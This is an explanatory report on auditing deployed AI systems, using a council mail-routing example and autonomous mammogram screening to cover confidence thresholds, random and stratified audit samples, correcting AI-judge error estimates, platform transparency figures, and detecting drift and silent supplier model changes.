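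*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the error rate among released cases is harder to control because the number of errors is divided by a number of releases that also varies. Raising the threshold can even increase this rate. If ten messages are released and only the most confident one is wrong, the rate is 10%, but a stricter threshold that releases only the five most confident raises it to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly when raising the threshold can increase the loss.

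*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases the system accepts and a second to decide how many possible answers it lists for each. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives one procedure for controlling the total error from released predictions and another for controlling their average error.

### When the new cases are different

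All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the council introduces new parking zones and 5% of its mail is soon about them. If the AI confidently misroutes 30% of those messages, it adds 150 errors a day, which alone exceeds the limit of 100. The formula would not show this increase, because it uses only the calibration messages.

A similar problem arose with Google's AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, followed by a live trial at 12 sites in which the AI didn't affect anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from the past ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

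If only the mix of messages has changed, the council can give more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. This needs an estimate of how the mix has changed, and it doesn't help if the right answers have changed too, for example because another office now handles tree roots. (Noticing such drift in time is a task for monitoring.)

Even without any change, the guarantee covers the mail as a whole, not each kind of message. It can hold, and the overall error rate can stay low, even if the AI misroutes every urgent message.

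### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening has a version of this arrangement with much higher stakes. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that its AI had received European certification to report mammograms without a radiologist when it classifies them as clearly normal, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). At least one radiologist reads each of the others. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% turn out normal, according to Vara.

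The evidence comes largely from the PRAIM study, which Vara, in its press release, calls an important basis for the certificate. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Bunk co-founded the company.

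The AI gave each examination a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looked, and tagged 262,055 of them, or 56.7%, as normal. Of the 2,881 cancers the programme detected, doctors confirmed 45 in women whose examinations the AI had tagged normal. A random selection of the same size would have included about 1,630. The programme detected one cancer for every 5,800 examinations tagged normal and one for every 70 of the rest, so the score separated low-risk examinations from the others very well.

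However, PRAIM didn't test what the certificate allows, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Radiologists still read every examination, which is how they found the 45 cancers. Without those readings, the women would have received a normal result. The count of 45 is a minimum because it leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Those cancers are found only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, so the researchers needed two to three more years of follow-up to count them.

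The "normal" tag may also have affected the radiologists. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged normal when at least one of the two radiologists used the software that displays the AI's results, and 2.3 when neither did. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the tag may not have caused the difference. But if the higher rate applied to every examination tagged normal, those examinations would contain about 61 detectable cancers instead of the 45 found.

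Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, a scenario they call fictitious. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This is a weaker case for leaving the radiologists out than it seems, because the gain depends heavily on a separate feature, which alerts radiologists when they have passed an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A programme can use the alerts and still have people read every examination, as in the actual study, where detection rose by 17.6%. Leaving the examinations tagged normal unread would have reduced that gain to 16.7%.

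In the group that used AI, this difference comes from 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds reading each of these examinations, so with two readings each, they spent about 168 hours per cancer found. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs 150 euros, that is about 25,000 euros per cancer, which a health service might well think worth paying. The better arguments for automation are that radiologists are scarce and that their readings also do harm. To find those 20 cancers, they called back 1,885 other women in whom doctors confirmed no cancer.

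A Spanish trial of a different company's AI came closer to testing the arrangement itself. It included 31,301 women, according to the Institut national du cancer. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells the AI, explains that the trial assessed every examination both by the usual double reading and by a method in which radiologists skip the low-risk ones. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI removed about two-thirds of the examinations from the radiologists' work and that cancer detection rose by 15%. But recalls also rose by almost 15%, whereas they fell by 15% in PRAIM's calculation. A programme therefore can't count on fewer false alarms just because radiologists skip the normal cases.

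Breast screening is a high-impact setting because a missed cancer can kill, and a woman with a normal result has no reason to suspect a mistake. The argument for releasing selected examinations is that errors in them are very unlikely. An error there would still be as grave as in any other case, so the choice of threshold matters greatly. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system whose makers set its threshold to keep either 99% or 97% of cancers out of the released group. The 97% setting would release three times as many cancers.

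Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, since national guidelines would have to allow it. Its monitoring system returns a site to full radiologist reading if performance moves outside set limits. A council has much less at stake when it releases mail, and it can easily copy that precaution.

### Confident errors and reviewers who see only doubtful cases

Of the council's 105 remaining errors under the stricter threshold, 64 are in messages the AI was confident about. Clerks never see these, and raising the threshold further would send the most confident ones to them last. An AI tends to be confidently wrong where its training data contained a consistent mistake, or where a new kind of message looks like a familiar one. The council can find such errors only by checking some of the released messages.

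Clerks who see only doubtful messages may also lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. In PRAIM, doctors found cancer in 0.6% of all the women screened but in 1.4% of those whose examinations the AI hadn't tagged normal. A radiologist who read only the second group would see cancer more than twice as often, and might start to find ordinary images suspicious. A new clerk who has read only doubtful messages has no ordinary ones to compare them with.

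The council therefore can't assume that its 70% catch rate still applies. If the clerks catch only half of the errors in the harder messages, they will correct 68 a day instead of 95. They might instead catch more than 70%, because frequent errors keep them alert, so the council needs to measure the catch rate again after introducing the threshold.

Doubtful cases also take longer to review. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 67 seconds on examinations that the AI hadn't tagged normal and 39 seconds on those it had. Skipping the 59% of examinations tagged normal in the AI group would therefore save only about 46% of the reading time. If doubtful messages take the council's clerks longer too, Chow's limit rises, so fewer messages are worth sending to a clerk.

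One remedy is to mix some messages the AI was confident about into the clerks' queue without marking them. Adding 200 a day would cost about 80 euros at the usual price per check and give the clerks regular practice with normal mail.

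## Checking a sample of released outputs

Once most of the mail goes out without individual review, the council can measure how often the AI is wrong only if somebody checks some of the released messages afterwards. The council uses this audit sample to estimate how many errors the unchecked messages contain. Checking 100 messages a day corrects very few errors, since nearly 10,000 go out.

### Why the sample has to be random

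Most errors never lead to a complaint. Checking only the messages the AI was unsure about would also miss many errors, because more than half of those that remained under the stricter threshold were in messages it was confident about.

An error rate estimated from complaints can also be badly wrong. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can appeal when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all decisions is probably much lower, because people mostly appeal decisions they disagree with. But the reversals also exclude wrongful removals that users did not appeal. In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) nevertheless treated the outcomes of appeals as the relevant measure of how well its automated removals worked.

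In a random sample, every released message is equally likely to be selected, whether or not anyone would have complained about it. The software should draw the sample only after the messages have gone out, so that nobody can take special care over the selected ones.

### How many messages to check

If a share p of released messages is wrong and the council checks n of them, the 95% margin of error is about

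1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an error rate of 2%, a week's 500 checks give an estimate within about 1.2 percentage points, and a month's 2,100 give one within about 0.6. After a week, the council can't tell whether the AI is better than the sorters, who misrouted 3%. After a month it usually can. One day's result means very little, because an AI with a 2% error rate will make no errors in the day's 100 on about one day in eight, and five or more on about one day in twenty. (Control charts, which plot such counts over time, help to separate a real rise from chance.)

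The margin depends on the number of messages checked and hardly at all on the share they represent. Some rules still set a share. In the United States, federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 requires laboratories to have a supervisor or a suitably experienced technologist re-examine the slides from at least 10% of the cervical smear cases read as negative. A laboratory with 2,000 negative cases a year rereads 200 at that minimum, and if it finds no mistakes, its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If a laboratory with 100,000 cases rereads 10,000 and finds no mistakes, the upper limit is 0.03%.

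The smear rule applies to human readers, but it addresses the same problem of unnoticed errors. It is stricter than the council's audit because laboratories must finish the second reading before reporting the selected results. If the council also checked 10%, it would review 1,000 messages a day for 400 euros instead of 100 for 40 euros. The monthly margin of error would shrink from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points, which is unlikely to change any decision about parking permits.

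The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) normally expects a responsible person to confirm that an output is correct before its release. It accepts that sampling may be enough for repetitive work such as text recognition, in which software turns scanned pages into text, but it does not specify how many outputs to check. For low-risk uses in general, it tells reviewers to verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. An audit of scanned forms should follow that advice and count wrong fields, because a misread digit in a payment matters more than a misread letter in a street name.

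Oregon also wants the reviewer to be able to say, before release, that any mistake is their responsibility. That is a lot to ask of a reviewer who has seen only a sample of the pages. It makes more sense to hold someone responsible for the sample size and the error rate they accepted.

### Finding rare and serious errors

Ten of the council's 10,000 daily messages are urgent, so a random daily sample of 100 will include an urgent message about once every ten working days. If the AI misroutes 2% of urgent messages, the sample will include a misrouted one about once every two years. A sample of released messages will include urgent ones even less often, because the filter sends nine of the ten to clerks. Only one remains among the 9,700 messages released each day, and a random 100 will include it about once every 97 working days.

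Stratified sampling helps with this. The council divides the mail into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each, checking a larger share where errors are likelier or more serious. It can't form a group of missed urgent messages, because the filter didn't recognise them. But many of them probably scored just below the level at which the filter flags a message. Suppose that 700 released messages a day are near misses of this kind. The council spends 40 of its 100 daily checks on them and 60 on the rest, with these results after a month:

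| Group | Released per day | Checked in the month | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 700 | 840 | 67 | 8% |
| All others | 9,000 | 1,260 | 19 | 1.5% |

In total, 86 of the 2,100 checked messages were wrong, or 4.1%. That figure is too high for the mail as a whole, because near misses make up 40% of the sample but only 7% of the mail. The council has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the mail:

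(700 × 8% + 9,000 × 1.5%) / 9,700 ≈ 2.0%.

Forgetting this step can easily alarm a head of department. The uneven sample is almost as precise as an even one, since the overall margin of error rises only from 0.60 to 0.64 points. If missed urgent messages are always near misses, the sample will now include one about every 17 or 18 working days.

That is still too few urgent messages to estimate how often the AI misroutes them, so the council should also investigate urgent cases that arrived late. The offices that deal with gas leaks and evictions can log every such case, and an auditor can trace each message to see where it went.

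Laboratories use both approaches. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that the 10% include random cases as well as women at increased risk of cervical cancer. The federal rules also require laboratories to look back at earlier negative cases, where the rate of missed findings can be much higher, as an older table from the US public-health agency CDC shows. When one teaching hospital rescreened 3,962 smears, chosen partly at random and partly from high-risk patients, the rate was 0.28%, or about 11 smears. The rates were many times higher in studies that reread the earlier negative smears of women later diagnosed with serious abnormalities. These studies can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, because they start with patients who turned out to be ill, and a reader who knows the diagnosis is more likely to see something on the slide.

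### Running the audit

The checker should choose an office before seeing the AI's choice, as in the shadow run. If the two choices differ, a second person decides between them without knowing which is the AI's. If the checker is wrong on 3% of messages and the AI on 2%, the second person settles about five messages a day. The second person should also read about ten of the messages on which the checker and the AI agreed, in case both tend to make the same mistake. At 0.40 euros per reading, the whole audit costs about 46 euros a day.

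High agreement between two checkers can be misleading when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders both accept 85 of 100 items, both reject 5, and disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but each rejected ten and only five of those were the same. Two graders who each rejected 10% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the council's checkers scored that low, its measured error rate would depend heavily on which checker was on duty.

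A written error scale makes the checkers' judgements more consistent. An error might count as minor if the office forwards the message the same day, moderate if the answer comes late, and serious if the message was urgent or the error exposed private information. Each level needs a few real examples. The council also needs to notice when the checkers' standards shift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. The company attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labelled the samples. To detect such shifts, the council can keep a few hundred old messages with settled answers and slip some into the checkers' queue every quarter.

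The team that runs the AI shouldn't draw the sample, grade it or decide which errors count. It may dispute a grade, but someone else should rule on the dispute. In a small council, clerks from the offices that receive the outputs could do the checking and report to the internal auditor.

### AI judges

A second AI model, known as an AI judge, can grade every released message for much less than a clerk would cost. But the judge will pass some wrong messages and flag some correct ones, so the share it flags isn't the error rate.

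Suppose the council tests a judge on messages with known answers, and it catches 80% of real errors and passes 96% of correct outputs. It then flags 5% of the mail. If θ is the true error rate, the flagged share consists of real errors and false alarms:

0.05 = 0.80 × θ + 0.04 × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.05 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) ≈ 1.3%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge flags 500 out of 10,000 messages. About 105 of those are real errors, 395 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 26 errors. The uncorrected error rate of 5% is then nearly four times the true rate of about 1.3%.

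The bias can also go the other way. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is above 75%. They note that people commonly report the raw score anyway.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the 96% figure. If the judge passes 95% of correct outputs, the same 5% flag rate implies no errors, and if it passes 97%, the error rate is 2.6%. Measuring that figure to within one point takes about 1,500 messages that a person has confirmed are correct, and the error rate is still uncertain by about 1.3 points either way. If people instead checked 1,500 random messages and the council estimated the error rate from those checks alone, the margin would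 be about 0.6 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly gave a more precise result than using them to calibrate the judge. The gap was smaller for stronger judges, and on an easier benchmark even a fairly small model gave a more precise result once calibrated than the labels did alone. A judge also helps most when about half the outputs are wrong, which is far from the error rate in the council's mail. The council might still gain by using one calibration for many months, provided the judge's accuracy stays the same.

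The judge's catch rate is hard to measure because errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 500 messages contains about ten errors, and if the judge catches eight of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The council should therefore also test the judge on known errors from its shadow run and earlier audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used the correction on 65,704 pairs that an AI had classified as similar or not. In testing, the classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, or 3.2%, so its true false-alarm rate could be between 1% and 9%. If it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the researchers set the estimated share of similar pairs to zero. In an audit, an estimate of zero would mean that real errors couldn't be distinguished from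 the judge's false alarms.

Judges are more useful for finding errors than for counting them. About one in five flagged messages is wrong, compared with one in 76 across all the mail. A clerk's check of an ordinary message pays for itself when the error rate is above 14.3%, so if the judge runs before release and costs little, the council should send its flagged messages to clerks. The council must still sample the unflagged messages at random, because they include the errors the judge missed.

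### Judges that share the AI's faults

The correction assumes the judge is equally accurate on every output it grades. If the council's AI and its judge both learned the sorters' mistake about tree roots, the judge will pass that mistake every time. Two models from one developer may also have learned from much of the same data.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how unevenly judges perform. He summarised each judge by J, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, one that guesses scores 0, and the council's judge would score 0.76. Two judges graded exam answers from two smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

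| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, the Gemma judge was far worse at grading answers from the older Gemma 3 than answers from Qwen. Mistakes shared by the two Gemma models could contribute to this gap, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large, from a different company, was even closer to chance on the same Gemma 3 answers. Gemma 3's wrong answers may simply have been convincing. Choosing a judge from another developer is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge's mistakes will be independent of the model's.

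A calibration may not carry over from one model to another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a single calibration for both models made the better one look clearly worse. The council therefore has to test its judge again whenever the vendor replaces the routing model, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### Combining a judge with human checks

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over all the mail and adds a correction from the messages that people have checked. Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of a month's mail. Among the 2,100 messages in the audit sample, it flags 5.4% and people find errors in 1.3%. The estimate is

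5.0% + (1.3% − 5.4%) = 0.9%.

The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of all the mail, so the sample probably had a slightly higher error rate, and the formula lowers the estimate. But the judge raises so many false alarms that this adjustment is far too strong. The adjusted estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the human checks alone.

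A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. The best weight here is about 0.2, so the estimate becomes 1.3% + 0.2 × (5.0% − 5.4%), or about 1.2%. The margin is slightly smaller than with the human checks alone, as if people had checked about 2,500 messages instead of 2,100. With a judge that caught 95% of errors and passed 99.5% of correct outputs, the same 2,100 checks would be as precise as about 6,500 human checks alone. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable even with poor judges.

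This method requires the checked messages to resemble the rest of the mail, as the council's daily random sample does. Lee and colleagues point out that the method becomes biased if the checked set has a different error rate, for example because someone filled it with difficult cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still be used with such a set, but only if the judge's two accuracy figures are the same for that set as for the rest of the mail.

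### Error rates that platforms publish

The DSA requires online platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. A common template applies to data from July 2025 onwards. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Accuracy is the share of judgements that were right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged.

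| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows why it is risky to rely on accuracy alone. Taken literally, the figures mean that about 1% of the posts broke the rules and the software found almost none of them. A system that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. The recall figure may well be a reporting error or follow an unusual definition, since YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements. Snapchat's three figures can't describe a single set of posts, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall must have an accuracy of at least about 89%.

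Small error rates still affect many people at this scale. TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. If 2.4% of the automatic removals were wrong, TikTok made about 2.5 million mistakes. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

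Comparing reports over time is risky too. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The later figure of 91.8% probably reflects a different measure more than a sudden decline in accuracy.

The same errors can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten of the company's removals worldwide was wrong, but that fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were wrongly removed. For a user whose post was removed, the first figure is the estimated chance that Meta made a mistake. Neither figure includes the harmful posts that stayed up.

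The Act also requires the largest platforms to break down accuracy by official EU language, because a good average can hide poor results in a less widely spoken language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, X covered only seven of the 24 languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The platforms calculate all these figures themselves, so a council shouldn't treat them as targets for its own audit.

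### Failures outside the outputs

Matthew Arthurs's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, warns against "confusing a sample of decisions with a system for governing decisions". It describes an insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week, while the share reviewers check falls from 10% to perhaps 5%. The insurer can still point to a documented review, although people never see most of the decisions.

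The falling percentage is a weak part of the argument, because five per cent of 5,000 is 250 decisions, which gives a more precise error rate than the earlier sample of 100. But Arthurs is right that a sample of outputs can't reveal everything that goes wrong before or after the AI produces them. If the council's web form crashes, the lost messages never become outputs, so no auditor can select them. If the AI correctly sends a message to the housing office and nobody there opens the inbox, the audit still counts the output as correct. Jarmak's review of coding agents found that many apparent failures of a model began elsewhere in the system, such as in the software that tested its work.

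The DSA tries to cover both kinds of failure. In addition to the published error rates, it has outside auditors assess the largest platforms' safeguards every year (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The consultancy KPMG (2026) finds that audit results are steadily improving, but that platforms still have difficulty with content moderation and transparency reporting.

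A council can do something similar on a small scale. Each day it can compare the number of messages received with the number delivered, which would reveal a crashed form within hours. It can also take five messages a day from the incoming mail, before the AI handles them, and follow each one until the resident has an answer. Arthurs suggests recording which model version produced each output, who owned the decision, how often people overrode the AI, and what the organisation did when performance left the agreed limits. An auditor who finds six misrouted messages can then tell whether the same model version handled them all.

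## Detecting changes in inputs, models and error rates

The council can use an audit sample to estimate how often its AI was wrong last month. The rate may be different next month because the mail, the council's offices and the software keep changing. The council therefore has to watch for drift, which is a change in the inputs, the right answers or the model that can alter the error rate.

If the council introduces a tax on second homes, residents will ask questions that the AI has never seen. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change in inputs "data drift" in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works. They use "concept drift" for a change in how inputs relate to the right outputs. This happens when two council offices merge and the smaller one's inbox closes. Residents write the same messages as before, but some of them should now go to a different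 inbox. The supplier may also update the model, which can then send an unchanged message to a different office.

Suppose an AI that routes mail has a 2% error rate, and an office that receives 4% of the mail closes in a merger. The AI keeps sending that mail to an inbox nobody reads, so the error rate rises to nearly 6%. Input statistics would not reveal the change, because the messages look the same as before, as do the AI's choices and its confidence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If two situations leave identical records but the system is doing its job in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the records can't distinguish them, and adding more monitors of the same sort doesn't help. Someone has to supply outside information, such as a current list of what each office does.

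For a merger, the simplest protection is a rule that anyone who reorganises an office tells the person responsible for the AI beforehand. But many changes are less formal, and a new head of department may ask for noise complaints to go to a different team without anyone considering how this affects the AI.

### Comparing the mail with an earlier period

The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, measures how far the make-up of a set of cases has moved. The council divides its messages into groups, for example by the office the AI chose, and calculates

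PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e),

where e is a group's share in a reference period, a is its share now, and the sum runs over all the groups. If no share has changed, the index is zero.

Suppose the new tax raises the tax office's share from 10% to 15% and the other eleven offices shrink in proportion. The tax office contributes 0.05 × ln(1.5), or about 0.020, and the others contribute 0.003 between them, so the index is 0.023. The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change and a value above 0.25 as a substantial one. The council would therefore conclude that little had changed, although the tax office now receives 500 extra messages a day and nobody has tested the AI on them. The tax office's share would have to more than double, to about 21%, before the index reached 0.1.

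These cut-offs have a weak basis because they ignore the number of cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites a proof that the index, suitably rescaled, follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. The proper limit therefore falls as the samples grow and rises with the number of groups. With twelve offices and 10,000 messages on each of two days, chance alone would push the index above 0.004 only one time in twenty. With two samples of 100 messages each, the index would average about 0.22 without any change and exceed 0.25 about a third of the time.

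A limit of 0.004 would be useless in practice because Monday's mail really differs from Thursday's. The council would do better to calculate the index for every week of the past year and set the alarm above its normal range.

A permutation test can compare measurements that don't fall into categories, such as message lengths or the AI's confidence scores. Suppose the average score was 97.1% in 100 messages from a normal week and is 95.8% in 100 messages from this week, a gap of 1.3 points. The council mixes all 200 scores together, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and records the gap between the group averages, then repeats this 1,000 times. If only eight of the random splits produce a gap of 1.3 points or more, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The test doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, but it does assume that the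 messages are independent of each other, so forty copies of one campaign letter would make the result unreliable.

### Charting the error rate

The daily audit can detect any of the three changes if the checkers know the current right answers. But the error rate in a small sample varies by chance, so the council needs a rule for deciding when a high weekly rate likely reflects a real change.

A control chart plots the error rate of each sample against a fixed limit, commonly three standard errors above the normal rate. With 500 audits a week and a normal rate of 2%, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or about 0.63 points. The limit is therefore about 3.9%, so 20 or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. If the true rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every six years.

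If the true error rate rises to 4%, the checkers will find an average of 20 errors a week, so the chart will raise an alarm in the first full week only about half the time. In more than one case in five, it will raise no alarm in the first two full weeks. If the rise can begin on any day of the week, the alarm comes after about ten working days on average. At about 200 extra errors a day, that delay lets through about 2,000 extra errors, costing about 8,000 euros.

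The council can also lower the limit to two standard errors, or 17 errors a week. It would then notice the rise in the first full week nearly four times in five, but would get a false alarm about every nine months. For a mailroom, the lower limit is worthwhile if a false alarm takes an afternoon to investigate.

A weekly chart forgets everything at the end of each week, so 18 errors in each of three consecutive weeks never trigger it. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, remembers. Each day, the council adds the number of errors found to a running score and subtracts a reference value. If the score falls below zero, it restarts at zero:

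score today = max(0, score yesterday + errors today − 2.9).

Each day, the score changes by the number of errors found minus a reference value, but it never goes below zero. A day's 100 audits should find two errors at the normal 2% rate and four if the rate doubles to 4%. The best reference value is (4 − 2) / ln(4/2), or about 2.9, the daily count that is equally likely under either rate. This is the same logic as Wald's sequential test, with the floor at zero added. The score tends to fall by 0.9 on a normal day and rise by 1.1 a day once the rate has doubled.

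Suppose the council sounds the alarm when the score reaches 8, and the checkers find 1, 5, 4, 2, 6, 3 and 6 errors on seven consecutive days. The scores on those days are 0, 2.1, 3.2, 2.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 8.6, so the alarm sounds on the seventh day. The table compares this chart with the weekly one, using approximate averages in working days.

| | Weekly chart, limit of 3.9% | Cumulative sum, alarm at 8 |
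|---|---|---|
| Time between false alarms at a 2% error rate | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Delay after a rise to 3% | over 40 | 28 |
| Delay after a rise to 4% | 10 | 8 |

The cumulative sum detects a sudden doubling of the error rate about two days, or 400 errors, sooner than the weekly chart, with slightly fewer false alarms. Its advantage is larger for a smaller rise, which can go undetected on the weekly chart for two months.

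Both charts assume that every message is equally likely to be checked. If the council checks extra messages that nearly triggered the urgent-mail filter, as in its uneven audit, the checkers find about four errors a day even when the system is working normally. The council would then need a separate chart for each group of messages. Neither chart will detect a rise in errors among urgent messages, because the audit includes so few of them.

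### Estimating accuracy before the answers arrive

Audits are quick in a mailroom, where a clerk can see at once which office is right, but a lender may wait two years to learn that it shouldn't have approved a loan. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, quote research that describes true answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Naveed and colleagues note that organisations that can't measure accuracy track changes in inputs and predictions instead.

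An AI's confidence scores give a more direct estimate of the error rate. If the scores are calibrated, their average over a day's mail equals the expected share of messages routed correctly. An average of 98% implies about 200 errors in 10,000 messages. If the average falls to 96%, the council can expect about 400. It can make this estimate the same evening, without anyone reading a message.

The council can also apply the error rates from its shadow run to the new mix of mail. Suppose the AI misrouted 6% of tax questions and 1.8% of everything else. If tax questions rise from 5% to 15% of the mail, the expected overall error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%.

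Both methods assume that the AI is as likely as before to be wrong on a message of a given kind or score. The new tax could easily break that assumption, just as new parking zones could break the one behind the confidence threshold. The estimate would then miss most of the AI's confident errors on unfamiliar questions. Neither method detects the errors caused by the office merger. The AI's confidence about the closed inbox doesn't change, so the estimated accuracy stays at 98% while the real accuracy drops to about 94%.

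A falling estimate is therefore a good reason to audit more messages that week. A steady estimate is no reason to audit fewer.

### Suppliers that change the model

Many organisations send each case to a supplier's AI model instead of running their own. They request the model by name, but the supplier can change what runs under that name, even if the name includes a date that suggests a fixed version. The supplier may replace the model, alter its safety filters or hidden instructions, or switch to a cheaper compressed version.

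Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 hosted language models from ten suppliers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only jumps that were very large, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models.

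That is just under one change per model per year, but the rate varied widely by supplier. Models hosted by Fireworks changed about twice a year. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI models over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes a year. No supplier confirmed any of the changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. One of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

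*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same first author, describes a method that needs only the model's reply, which is useful because many suppliers don't reveal the probabilities. The researchers search for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. After even a tiny change in the model, a prompt that used to produce both words may produce only one. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the supplier's public log, where the supplier reported redirecting the name of one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The researchers had chosen cheap models on which the method worked, so eight in 53 may not be typical. Hourly monitoring would cost about half a dollar per model per year.

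Both methods detect that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse. They can also detect unintended faults. Chauvin and Lalanne's paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its models' responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

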